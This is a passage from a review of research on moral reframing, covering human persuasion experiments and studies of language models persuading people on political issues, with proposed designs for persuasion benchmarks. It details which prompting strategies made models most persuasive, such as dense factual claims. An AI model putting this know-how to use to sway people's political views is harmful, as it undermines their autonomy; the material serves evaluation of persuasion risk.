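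The two megastudies had different results for donations. Voelkel and colleagues found no message that increased them, while in the other study the purity appeal increased them by 7% of the maximum donation. The writing task may explain some of the difference. A person who has just written a paragraph about keeping the national parks pure has put in more effort than someone who has read one, and may feel committed to acting on it. If so, the moral frame caused only part of the increase.

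### Persuasion without matching

The purity appeal worked as campaigning, but that doesn't show that moral reframing works for the reason the theory gives, which is that the message fits the reader's values. Testing this requires at least two frames and two kinds of reader. Goldwert and colleagues compared the purity appeal with no intervention, and did not include a version of the same text and writing task rewritten around care.

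Their results by party give a rough indication of whether matching mattered. If conservatives responded to the appeal because purity is one of their values, it should have worked considerably better on Republicans than on everyone else. It raised financial advocacy by 7 points among Republicans and by 6 points in the whole sample. The interval for Republicans is wide enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction, but these results don't suggest that the appeal depended on matching readers' values. It may have succeeded simply because it was a good text about places Americans love.

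A morally framed message can have a sizeable average treatment effect and a matching effect close to zero. The reverse is also possible, as in 2015, when the article presenting gay couples as patriotic Americans had little effect on the average reader but a clear effect on conservatives.

The distinction affects how to interpret a language model's score. Suppose a developer tells a model to use purity arguments with conservatives, and their views move by 6 points. This result alone doesn't show that the model is dangerous because it can exploit people's moral values. The model might also move liberals by 6 points with the same arguments, or conservatives by 6 points with arguments about harm. In either case, the model would be persuasive without matching its arguments to its audience's values, and giving it information about its audience would add little. An experiment that tests only the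 matched combination cannot distinguish these cases.

### Is it the right match?

Defenders of moral reframing can reply that many of these experiments matched messages to people badly because they used party or ideology as a stand-in for values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 3,455 participants. It identified each person's top moral value and compared messages tailored to that value with messages based on an assumed top value.

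Care was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages that appealed to a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about climate change, support for climate policies and similar outcomes across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An article about purity would therefore be the wrong message for most conservatives, which may be why choosing messages by political affiliation so often fails.

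This is the best recent evidence in favour of matching, but differences between the messages could also explain the result. When most people put care first, most matched messages are about care and most mismatched ones are about something else. If the care message is also the most persuasive for everybody, matched messages will be more persuasive on average even if fit makes no difference. To isolate the effect of fit, researchers have to compare how the same message affects people who put its value first and people who don't.

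*Green and Good?* (2024), a pre-registered experiment, also measured people's values directly. It assigned 715 Americans either to read a climate message built on one of the five foundations or to a control group. A frame that matched the reader's values raised neither support for climate policy nor ratings of the message's effectiveness, while a mismatched frame lowered the ratings. The conspiracy experiments showed that such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring attitude change, but Reinero and colleagues also found that a mismatch can do harm.

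If a matching effect comes entirely from the harm done by mismatched messages, a campaigner who knows everyone's values has no advantage over one who sends everyone a plain message. A campaigner who guesses people's values wrong is less persuasive than either.

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, dispute the usual theory in another way. They argue that earlier experimenters set out to test whether liberals respond to individualising arguments and conservatives to binding ones, and did not seriously consider that conservatives might respond to both. Surveys suggest that they should, because conservatives care about both kinds of foundation to a similar degree. In Jansson and Strimling's own sample, conservatives scored 3.2 on the individualising foundations and 2.9 on the binding ones, on a scale from 0 to 5, while liberals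 scored 3.7 and 1.8.

To test this, the researchers asked people how much they agreed with nine positions, including universal health care, military spending and a ban on pornography, and asked again a week later. By then, one group had read a short binding argument for each position, a second group had read individualising arguments, and a third had read nothing. Of the 375 people who passed the attention checks, 18% were moderates. The table leaves them out and shows the average change in agreement among the liberals and conservatives. The scale runs from −100 to 100, so 10 points here correspond to 5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

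| | No argument | Binding arguments | Individualising arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | 5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

Individualising arguments beat binding ones by 11.1 points among liberals and by 1.2 points among conservatives. The matching effect is the difference between these two numbers, 9.9 points, and nearly all of it comes from liberals, who did not respond to the binding arguments. The table suggests that arguments about care and fairness would work as well on conservatives as arguments about loyalty and purity. Someone who saw only the interaction might advise campaigners to use loyalty and purity.

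The experiment is too small to settle the question. With about 54 conservatives in each group, the interval around that 1.2-point difference runs from roughly −6 to 8. Many conservatives already hold some of the positions, such as banning pornography, so the experiment tested matching more than reframing. The earlier experiment on same-sex marriage also provides contrary evidence. Conservatives who read its fairness article scored almost the same as those who read about skiing, which suggests that an individualising argument did not change their views on that issue.

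Jansson and Strimling's results on values do support the theory. Each extra point on the individualising score went with 10.7 points more change among people who read individualising arguments, and each extra point on the binding score went with 6.9 points more among those who read binding arguments. Once the analysis included these scores, ideology no longer predicted anything. *Green and Good?*, by contrast, found no matching effect even when it measured values directly.

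Evidence from outside climate policy also suggests that values matter more than party. *The right message can shift support for universal basic income* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey experiment with more than 2,000 Americans. Framing a basic income in terms of social equality or family tradition shifted attitudes in both parties, and people's views on equality and tradition shaped their reactions more than their party did.

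Jansson and Strimling's data also help explain why single experiments disagree so much. The week-to-week change in people's answers had a standard deviation of 48 points for a typical single issue, but only 18 for the average of all nine issues. With 54 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 9 points for one issue and 3.5 for the average. An 8-point effect would therefore be too small to detect on one issue and just detectable on the average. Most reframing experiments have used one issue and one text for each frame, so their results depend a great deal on which issue and texts the researchers picked.

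### Political framing and publication bias

Research on moral reframing is part of a much larger literature on political framing. A meta-analysis that pooled 138 political framing experiments found that frames shifted attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.11. When participants also saw a competing frame, the effect was 0.18. People in a real campaign usually hear from both sides, so 0.18 is probably the better guide to a frame's effect outside an experiment.

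Even these averages may be too high for moral messages. The most successful intervention in Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy, which faced no opposing message, reached 0.30 on its best outcome. Climate change may be an unusually hard issue to persuade people on, because Americans have argued about it for decades and many have made up their minds. But it is also known that published effect sizes tend to be too large.

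Publication bias arises because journals prefer positive results and researchers often don't write up the others. The table of results from 2013 and 2015 in the previous section shows how this inflates an effect. Its intervals imply that many of the differences had a standard error of about 0.17 points, so such a difference has to reach 0.33 points to be significant. If the true difference were 0.15, every significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice the true size, and a reader who saw only the significant estimates couldn't tell.

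Repeating experiments would expose such errors, but psychologists seldom do it. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, which replicates a study of a different way to appeal to conservatives, cites two surveys of the field. They found that replications made up just over 1% of articles in the top 100 psychology journals, and that only 3% of psychology journals explicitly said they accepted them. Crawford's failed 2018 replication of Wolsko and colleagues' experiment was not published, so for years somebody looking up the experiment would have found the original success but not the failure.

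Reviews of published work have the same problem, because they can only describe the experiments that researchers made public, and their conclusions will reflect any imbalance among those. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 randomised experiments from 34 publications, concludes that moral appeals can shift attitudes and behaviour, particularly when they fit the audience's ideology. It also reports that in some experiments a non-moral appeal worked as well or better, and that in others a moral appeal backfired among people who knew little about the issue or opposed the position.

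Voelkel and colleagues avoided this by publishing their megastudy as a registered report. The journal accepted their plan in principle in August 2023, two and a half years before it published the results, and so committed to printing them whatever they were. Their estimate of 1 to 4 points therefore deserves more weight than a larger average from the older literature. It is also close to the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues found for messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

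### What a benchmark can take from this record

The method is still sound despite the failed replications, because random assignment, a control group and a regression with an interaction term give a valid estimate of the matching effect even if its true value is zero. Kim and colleagues used essentially the same design as the experiments they were checking, and were able to report that the effect wasn't there. A developer could use this design to test whether telling a model about its audience makes the model more persuasive.

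A benchmark could also take reference messages from this literature and show the same fixed texts to a separate group of participants in every run. For climate policy, good candidates are Goldwert and colleagues' purity appeal and a short statement of the scientific consensus. If a reference message moved people by 4 points in the spring and by nothing in the autumn, the participants may have stopped paying attention, or a change in the news may have hardened their views. A model's low score in the autumn would then be weak evidence that the model is unpersuasive. The benchmark would have to measure the reference message's effect in every run, because the size of the effect varies with the outcome and the sample.

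Published estimates of the matching effect vary too much to set a target for models. They range from zero, in both of Voit and colleagues' studies, to about 5 points on a 100-point scale, in Jansson and Strimling's experiment. A model that shows no matching effect has therefore not failed the test, since messages written by specialists in moral reframing often show none either. A developer who finds a large effect should first check whether the comparison message was a bad one, because the effect may not reflect any special ability of the model to match messages to moral values.

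## What happens when language models do the reframing

Computer scientists automated moral reframing before chatbots could do it on request. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) extended Project Debater, an IBM system that builds arguments out of sentences from 400 million news articles. The user chose a topic, a side and the moral foundations to appeal to. The program found sentences about the topic, discarded any that appealed to other foundations or to none, and arranged the rest into a short essay. One essay against globalisation built on the binding foundations focused on the loss of old traditions, while the version built on care and fairness discussed gender inequality and harm to indigenous peoples.

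The researchers asked three liberals and three conservatives to rank essays by how well each challenged or supported their own views. Liberals preferred the essays about care and fairness. Conservatives valued those too, but loyalty, authority and purity mattered more to them when an essay opposed their view. The rankings fit the theory, but they come from only six people and measure which essays readers thought were effective, not whether anyone's attitude changed.

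A current language model can do the same reframing in a live conversation with only a paragraph of instructions, so researchers can test it on tens of thousands of people.

### Eight sets of instructions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025 for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They used 19 language models and 707 political positions, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part in more than one experiment.

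Participants rated their agreement with the position on a three-item scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then talked with a model for two to ten turns and rated the position again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. People in the control group chatted about something harmless, such as pets or phones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the model one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others prescribed a strategy:

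- information: present new facts and evidence
- debate: combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections, as a professional advocate would
- norms: show that other people agree
- storytelling: tell personal stories
- deep canvassing: draw out the person's views before arguing, as some campaigners do on doorsteps
- moral reframing: argue from the person's own moral values

The last set described all of these strategies and let the model mix them.

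For moral reframing, the model first had to explore which values shaped the person's outlook and look for words that pointed to a moral foundation. Then it had to present the position as a way of upholding those values. Nobody filled in a questionnaire about morality, so the model had to infer people's values from what they wrote.

The table compares each strategy with the bare instruction to be persuasive. The first column of results combines all the experiments. The other two come from the third experiment, which used the newest models.

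| Instructions | Difference in persuasion, all experiments (points) | Difference in persuasion, third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Bare instruction | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
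| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Moral reframing persuaded people less than the bare instruction did, by 0.78 points (95% interval of about 0.33 to 1.23). The bare instruction moved people by 8.34 points compared with the control group, so the reframed conversations must still have moved them by about 7.5 points.

The shortfall is less consistent than it looks from the combined figure. The three experiments give four estimates, because the first included two conversations per person: −0.53, −0.25, −0.77 and −1.82. Only the last, from the third experiment, is significant on its own. The other three average −0.46, with an interval that just includes zero. Newer models may be worse at moral reframing relative to what they can do unaided, but the four estimates don't clearly differ by more than chance (p ≈ 0.08).

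For a benchmark, the 3.8-point gap between the best and worst instructions matters more than the exact rank of moral reframing. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.59 points. Two laboratories that gave the same model different instructions could therefore get scores further apart than those of two generations of models.

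### Do facts explain the ranking?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38), even though the models that made the most claims were often less accurate. On this account, moral reframing did badly because a model presents less evidence when it is discussing values.

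In the third experiment, the reframing conversations contained 2.2 fewer claims than those under the bare instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, that difference should produce a shortfall of about 0.7 points, but the actual shortfall was 1.82. Averaged over all the experiments, the reframing conversations contained about 1.1 fewer claims, which would account for about 0.3 of the 0.78 points. Missing facts therefore probably explain less than half of the shortfall, although the estimates are so imprecise that the missing facts could just about explain all of it.

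Some other results fit the explanation poorly:

- In the third experiment, models arguing from norms made nearly three times as many claims as models under the bare instruction, and persuaded people slightly less.
- When told to use information, xAI's Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made 22. Yet GPT-4.5 moved people by 15.5 points and Grok-3 by only 11.8.
- Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of Meta's Llama models. This added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims.

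One possible reason is that a model arguing from norms can make many checkable claims about how many people support a policy, but these may persuade less than evidence that the policy works.

Information density remains a good predictor overall. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that commercial developers had fully trained. They got similar results when they replaced the count of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned. Those ratings are weaker evidence, because people who have just changed their minds may be more likely to say they learned a lot.

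The main limitation is that the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. They randomly assigned sets of instructions, each of which changed many things at once. The information instructions, for example, also told the model to address misconceptions, explain difficult ideas with analogies and avoid emotional appeals, any of which could have made it more persuasive. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is also very uncertain (0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99) because it is based on only eight sets of instructions.

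### Other explanations

The model may have used too much of the conversation to find out what people valued. The two strategies that begin with questions, moral reframing and deep canvassing, were the least persuasive. In a conversation of seven turns, two turns of questions leave much less time for argument. Deep canvassing also persuaded people 1.6 points less than moral reframing in the third experiment, although the two contained about the same number of claims. Asking questions may therefore reduce persuasion even when it doesn't displace facts, perhaps because people feel more attached to an opinion they have just spelled out.

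The model may also have guessed people's values wrongly. Somebody who calls a tax unfair may mean that it hurts the poor or that it takes money people have earned, and an argument that appeals to the wrong kind of fairness might annoy them. Reinero and colleagues found that climate messages based on a wrong assumption about people's values could backfire.

Hackenburg and colleagues' data would allow a partial test of this. In about half of the conversations, they gave the model the person's initial rating and written explanation and, in the later experiments, details such as age, party and ideology. This personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. Because they assigned it separately from the strategy, one could check whether it helped moral reframing more than it helped the other strategies. The test would be partial because a model given somebody's ideology still has to guess their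 values.

A third explanation is that the models followed the instructions badly. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for how strongly each strategy appeared. For every set of instructions, the assigned strategy got the highest average grade. The researchers advise readers to treat these grades cautiously, because no human checked them and one AI was judging the work of others. A high grade for moral reframing also wouldn't show that the model had identified the person's values correctly, only that it had talked about what it took them to be.

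Moral reframing may also work less well when an AI does it. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility for all the psychological strategies, since people may see an AI as less empathetic than a human canvasser. They stress that their results don't show that these strategies are less effective in general.

In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg and three colleagues had GPT-4 write persuasive messages using the language and beliefs of American partisans. Among 4,955 participants, these messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from messages that GPT-4 wrote without playing a role. But a writer can adopt a partisan's voice without finding an argument that fits the reader's values, so this result doesn't settle whether matching the arguments better to readers' values would have helped.

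Finally, fitting an argument to people's values may add very little, as it did in several of the human replications. The shortfall would then come entirely from the time and facts the model gave up.

A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Participants would first complete a moral foundations questionnaire, and the model would receive their scores. The researcher would randomly assign each person to one of six groups, combining a matched frame, a mismatched frame or no moral frame with a conversation containing few or many claims. A seventh group would talk to a model that had to discover their values by asking, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

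If the lack of facts was the problem, the matched frame should persuade at least as well as no frame once both messages contain the same number of claims. If wrong guesses or time spent on questions were the problem, the model given the scores should outperform the model that had to ask, and the transcripts would show how often the model that asked guessed wrong. If matching the frame adds nothing, matched and mismatched frames should persuade equally well.

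The experiment would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.78 points between two groups, judging by how much answers varied in the third experiment. Seven groups of that size would include more people than all three of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments combined, although pooling groups for some comparisons would reduce the number needed.

### A chatbot with people's questionnaire scores

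In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) did give the model information about people's moral values. In November 2024, they had American adults fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks, for instance, how much people agree that children need to learn respect for authority. They then randomly assigned 2,877 people either to a conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. GPT-4o received each person's scores and had about six exchanges to argue for transgender rights in terms of that person's strongest values.

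Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to GPT-4o felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the statistical adjustments. Across all outcomes, which included support for legal protections and willingness to sign a petition, the effects ranged from 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations. Most of these effects had faded a week later.

Dropout makes these figures less certain. In the conversation group, 12.2% of people left before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If the people who left were mostly those whom the conversation irritated, the rest would look more supportive even if nobody had changed their mind. The effects remained when Crabtree and colleagues reweighted the sample to correct for measured differences. They also calculated a worst case, in which dropout distorted the comparison as much as possible,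 and found that only the effect on people's intentions to act stayed above zero.

The experiment shows that a conversation of this kind can briefly shift attitudes. It can't show that matching the argument to people's values helped, because no group talked to a chatbot that used mismatched or generic arguments. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this. The control group didn't even have a conversation on another subject, so the effect includes everything that comes with six polite exchanges about transgender people, such as new facts or a sense of what answers the researchers hoped for.

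The transcripts at least let Crabtree and colleagues check whether the matching had happened. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how much GPT-4o emphasised each moral foundation, and got nearly identical results from a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o emphasised fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, even though participants' priorities varied much more. It emphasised both of a person's top two foundations in 36% of conversations, one of them in 48% and neither in 16%.

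GPT-4o did adapt slightly, giving loyalty about 6 percentage points more of its moral emphasis for participants with the highest possible loyalty score than for those with the lowest. But fairness is the usual argument for transgender rights, so most people who cared more about tradition or purity got much the same case that a liberal would have made unprompted. For many participants, the experiment therefore tested ordinary advocacy. Crabtree and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why the model adapted so little, including its safety training and the examples in their instructions.

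People whose conversations matched their values better warmed up more. Conversations that emphasised both of a person's top moral foundations were associated with a gain in warmth 4.8 points larger than those that emphasised neither (standard error 1.9). This is only suggestive, because people weren't randomly assigned to well-matched conversations. GPT-4o nearly always talked about fairness, so a good match usually meant that the person already cared about fairness. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for this, and for ideology and initial warmth, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between people.

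The conversation itself could also have created the association. A person who is already changing their mind might write that everyone deserves equal treatment, and GPT-4o would then take up the theme of fairness. The conversation would count as well matched, but the match would be a result of the person's openness to persuasion, not its cause.

### Checking which values the model used

Without the transcripts, readers would naturally have assumed that Crabtree and colleagues' experiment tested moral matching. Checking the transcripts for moral values is what psychologists call a manipulation check, a test of whether participants received the treatment the researcher intended.

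A benchmark should have coders record which moral foundations the model appealed to in a random sample of conversations. The coders should not know which frame the researcher assigned or how the participant scored on the questionnaire. They should also see the model's messages without the participant's replies, since a coder who has just read a participant praising tradition will be inclined to see an appeal to tradition in the model's answer. Some messages are hard to understand without the replies, so coders may need a neutral summary of each reply.

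Coders disagree about generated text, as they did about arguments written by people. When Alshomary and colleagues checked 100 of the automatic labels used to train the Moral Debater's classifier, at least one of the two checkers accepted 77, but both accepted only 44. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.40 across the five foundations. Current models interpret text much better, but a researcher can't establish that a model's labels are right if human coders don't agree on the right labels.

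Simple yes-or-no questions should again help. A language model can answer them for every conversation, and human coders can answer them for a few hundred. The coding model should come from a different developer than the persuader, as Gemini did for Crabtree and colleagues, because models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. The human sample is necessary even when two models agree, since both can be wrong.

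The results should appear as a table that shows, for each assigned frame, how often coders found each foundation, because a single average can hide a failure. Crabtree and colleagues also calculated an overall matching score of around 69 out of 100, which looks respectable even though the chatbot led with fairness nine times out of ten.

The frames should also differ only in moral content. They most need to match in length and in the number of checkable claims. This is hard because appeals to some values tend to include more facts than appeals to others. Crabtree and colleagues illustrate an appeal to authority with a GPT-4o message that cites the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization on transgender healthcare. Someone persuaded by that message may respect authority, or may only have learned that doctors support the treatment. If the authority conversations contained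 ten claims each and the purity conversations three, comparing them would partly measure the effect of information density.

A researcher can keep the number of words and claims similar across frames during the conversation. At each turn, the software would generate several replies, count the words and claims in each, and send one that falls within set limits. This may produce awkward arguments, since a message about the sanctity of human life doesn't need four statistics. A benchmark could therefore run a restricted version to test whether the frame itself matters, and an unrestricted version to measure how persuasive the model is when it is only told to use moral reframing.

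Dropping the conversations where the check finds the wrong frame would undo the random assignment. If a model drifts back to fairness mainly when people resist its appeals to loyalty, dropping those conversations removes the participants who are hardest to persuade and makes the loyalty frame look more persuasive than it is. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to. If the model often fails to use the intended frame, the researcher should rewrite the instructions and run the experiment again with new participants. Crabtree and colleagues recommend first testing a chatbot on invented questionnaire profiles, which would reveal an overreliance on fairness before anyone had paid for a sample.

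## Control groups and human comparisons

A persuasion score is a difference between two groups, so its meaning depends on the comparison group. Crabtree and colleagues compared people who talked to GPT-4o about transgender rights with people who had no conversation. The same conversations might have produced a different score if the control group had chatted about pets for ten minutes or read a leaflet from a campaign group.

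The table lists the usual choices for testing a model that argues for a policy in conversation.

| Comparison group | What the difference isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | The total effect of the session | Arguments, time spent thinking about the issue, contact with a chatbot, guesses about what the researchers want |
| Placebo article or video | The effect beyond that of doing some task | The same, except for the effort of doing a task |
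| Placebo conversation | The effect of discussing this issue with a model that takes a side | The model's arguments and the person's own thinking |
| Static message for the same policy | What conversation adds to a text | Replies to the person, length, time, number of claims |
| Conversation with a mismatched frame | Whether the fit between frame and values matters | Help from a good match, harm from a bad one, and any difference in quality between the frames |
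| Human-made advertisement | The model's lead over something campaigns already use | Author, medium, length, and the quality of that advertisement |
| Live human persuader | The model's lead over certain people in the same format | Those people's skill, preparation, motivation and typing speed |

### Placebo conversations

If the control group watches a placebo video, only the treatment group talks to a chatbot, and that experience could itself affect people's answers. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measures how conversations with models shift views on twelve policy topics, six of which concern how chatbots interact with people. A pleasant chat about anything might make someone more relaxed about chatbots, so the control group chatted with one about travel. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes the 2024 experiments that used GPT-4 Turbo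 to argue against conspiracy theories. The control group in those experiments also talked to GPT-4 Turbo, but about an unrelated topic.

Persuasion researchers used placebo controls before they studied chatbots. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, by Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, recommends a placebo wherever possible and describes a door-to-door canvassing experiment that used one. Canvassers can only persuade people who open the door, and placebo visits let researchers identify those people in the control group.

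A placebo's topic can also affect people's attitudes. For example, a chat about foreign travel might change how someone feels about military spending. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers choose placebos inconsistently, and advised them to average over many placebos when they don't know each one's side effects. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 placebo texts. A benchmark could similarly vary its placebo conversations by randomly assigning each person in the control group one of twenty harmless topics.

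Even a good placebo conversation does not separate the effect of the model's arguments from the effect of thinking about the issue. Some people who discuss military spending with a model for ten minutes would have changed their minds just by thinking about it for that long. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, addressed this by asking the control group to record their own views aloud. Another group talked to GPT-4o, which was not given a stance. Comparing that group with people whose model was instructed to argue that feminism had gone too far isolates the effect of the instruction, although a model with no assigned stance may still lean one way.

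### A one-sided control group

Google's Gemini 3 Pro results compare the chatbot with flashcards, which are a static message. Akbulut and colleagues explain that the cards deliberately favoured one side, as the chatbot did. An odds ratio of 1 therefore means the chatbot did as well as one-sided cards, which may themselves have persuaded many people.

In the health studies, people chose between two invented food supplements. Surprisingly, a chatbot with a side to argue for but no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. Without a group that saw nothing relevant, we can't tell whether the chatbot weakened that preference or merely persuaded people less than the cards did.

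The cards are a useful comparison because they are roughly what someone might read if they didn't ask a chatbot. In the policy studies, Google presented them as summaries of opinions from top search results. But if a developer rewrote the cards to be more convincing, every later model would score lower. For a benchmark, it is safer to calculate the main score against a placebo and keep a static message as an extra group.

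### A design for military spending

Suppose a benchmark tests how well a model can argue for high military spending. Participants first fill in a moral foundations questionnaire. For people who care more about fairness than about loyalty and authority, an argument framed around fairness is matched and one framed around loyalty and authority is mismatched. For everyone else, it is the other way round.

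The researcher then assigns people at random to one of eight groups. Six of the groups combine three kinds of frame with two formats. The numbers are invented averages of support for the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No assigned frame | Matched frame | Mismatched frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static message by the model | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| Conversation with the model | 56 | 57 | 53 |

The seventh group has a placebo conversation and averages 46. The eighth reads a message by a human author, such as the fairness article from the 2015 experiment, and averages 50. Everyone in the eighth group reads the same message, whatever their values.

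Each question needs its own subtraction:

| Question | Subtraction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How persuasive is the model in conversation? | Conversation without a frame − placebo conversation | 56 − 46 = 10 |
| Does a matched frame help? | Matched conversation − conversation without a frame | 57 − 56 = 1 |
| Does a mismatched frame hurt? | Conversation without a frame − mismatched conversation | 56 − 53 = 3 |
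| Does the fit of the frame matter? | Matched conversation − mismatched conversation | 57 − 53 = 4 |
| Does fit matter more in conversation than in a text? | Gap in conversation − gap in static messages | (57 − 53) − (51 − 48) = 1 |
| What does conversation add? | Conversation without a frame − static message without a frame | 56 − 50 = 6 |
| Does the model write a better message than the human author? | Static message without a frame − human message | 50 − 50 = 0 |
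| How much does a familiar message move this sample? | Human message − placebo conversation | 50 − 46 = 4 |

A developer who ran only the matched conversation and the placebo might report that moral reframing moves people by 57 − 46 = 11 points. The full design shows that the model achieves 10 of those points without moral reframing, and that most of the 4-point gap between matched and mismatched conversations arises because a bad match makes the model less persuasive.

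The matched and mismatched averages should give equal weight to the two kinds of participant. In the invented example from the first section, liberals averaged 48 after the fairness article and 40 after the other article, while conservatives averaged 66 and 68. With equal weights, the matched average is (48 + 68) ÷ 2 = 58 and the mismatched average is (40 + 66) ÷ 2 = 53. The gap of 5 is half of the 10-point interaction. If 80% of the sample were liberals and the researcher averaged all participants together, the gap would grow to 6.8, because the fairness article did better overall and would be the matched article for most participants.

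Two of the comparisons need care. With no assigned frame, the model chooses its own arguments, which may well be moral ones. If it argues from fairness unprompted, as GPT-4o did for transgender rights, people who care about fairness get nearly the same treatment with and without a matched frame. Also, the human message is a text while the placebo is a conversation, so the difference between their results includes any effect of chatting. Adding a ninth group that reads a placebo article would solve this problem. The researcher could include this group in the first round and drop it if the two placebos give the same result.

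The static messages also connect the benchmark to earlier research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most experiments on persuasion by language models used simple one-off tasks, such as rating a single static message.

### Campaign advertisements as the yardstick

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the closest existing thing to a benchmark across developers. Its two experiments involved 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

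In the first, in August 2025, the models argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges or that the federal minimum wage should stay at $7.25 an hour. A placebo group watched a 30-second video on an unrelated subject. On immigration, another group watched a 43-second video advertisement in which a person argued for the policy. Compared with the placebo, the advertisement raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The four models raised it by 20.3 points on average, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

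The comparison is realistic for a campaign choosing between the two, but it doesn't isolate the skill of the persuader. The conversations could last up to 500 seconds, and the chatbot's side of a typical one ran to more than 600 words. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025) gave the human more time in an earlier experiment, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against a three-minute video of a teacher, chosen because it had worked well in previous research. The chatbot raised support for the same tuition policy by 15.5 points and the teacher by 15.7. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the 43-second advertisement did at least as well as the teacher when the same group tested it in March 2025.

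The models' lead also depends on their instructions. Chen, Kalla and Le told half of the chatbots simply to persuade, and gave the rest the information instructions that had worked best in the UK experiments. The information instructions brought no overall advantage. GPT-4.1 raised support for the tuition policy by 22.0 points with the plain instructions but by 16.0 with the information instructions, only 2.5 points more than the advertisement. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the information instructions when the researchers combined the two issues. GPT-5.2's ratings of the conversations also showed more appeals to moral values under the plain instructions, so a condition with no assigned frame can still contain moral arguments.

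#### The video that failed

The minimum-wage experiment was also meant to include an advertisement, but a technical fault showed the participants assigned to it a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le moved these participants into the placebo group. This was reasonable because the assignment was random and nobody in the combined group had read or heard an argument. However, it made the control group a mixture of placebo and no treatment, and the fault left no human comparison for the models on this issue.

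To replace the missing result, the researchers used one from March 2025, when the same advertisement had raised opposition to the increase by 9.7 points. The March sample differed slightly from the August one, including in party and ideology, so they reweighted it to count people more heavily if others like them were more common in August. This lowered the advertisement's estimated effect to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

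Reweighting can correct only for the ten characteristics that both surveys measured, not for five months of news about wages and prices. The reweighted estimate also has a standard error of 0.8 points, half that of the original. Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The models still lead if we use the original estimate of 9.7 points, but by 3.9 points instead of 7.7.

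The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and no human comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le left out the comparison because the earlier models had already beaten the advertisement and they considered the existing human estimates reliable. But they had also changed the task so that each model argued against whatever the participant believed, whereas the August participants had watched the advertisement whether or not they agreed with it. The November results can still help to rank the models against one another, but they don't show how much more persuasive the newer models were than the advertisement.

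### Human experts as opponents

An advertisement can't answer questions, so to compare a model with people in the same format, researchers have to put a person at the other end of the chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the retitled version of the study of canvassers and debaters from the first section. Across four experiments, 6,923 people in the UK took part in 18,978 text conversations.

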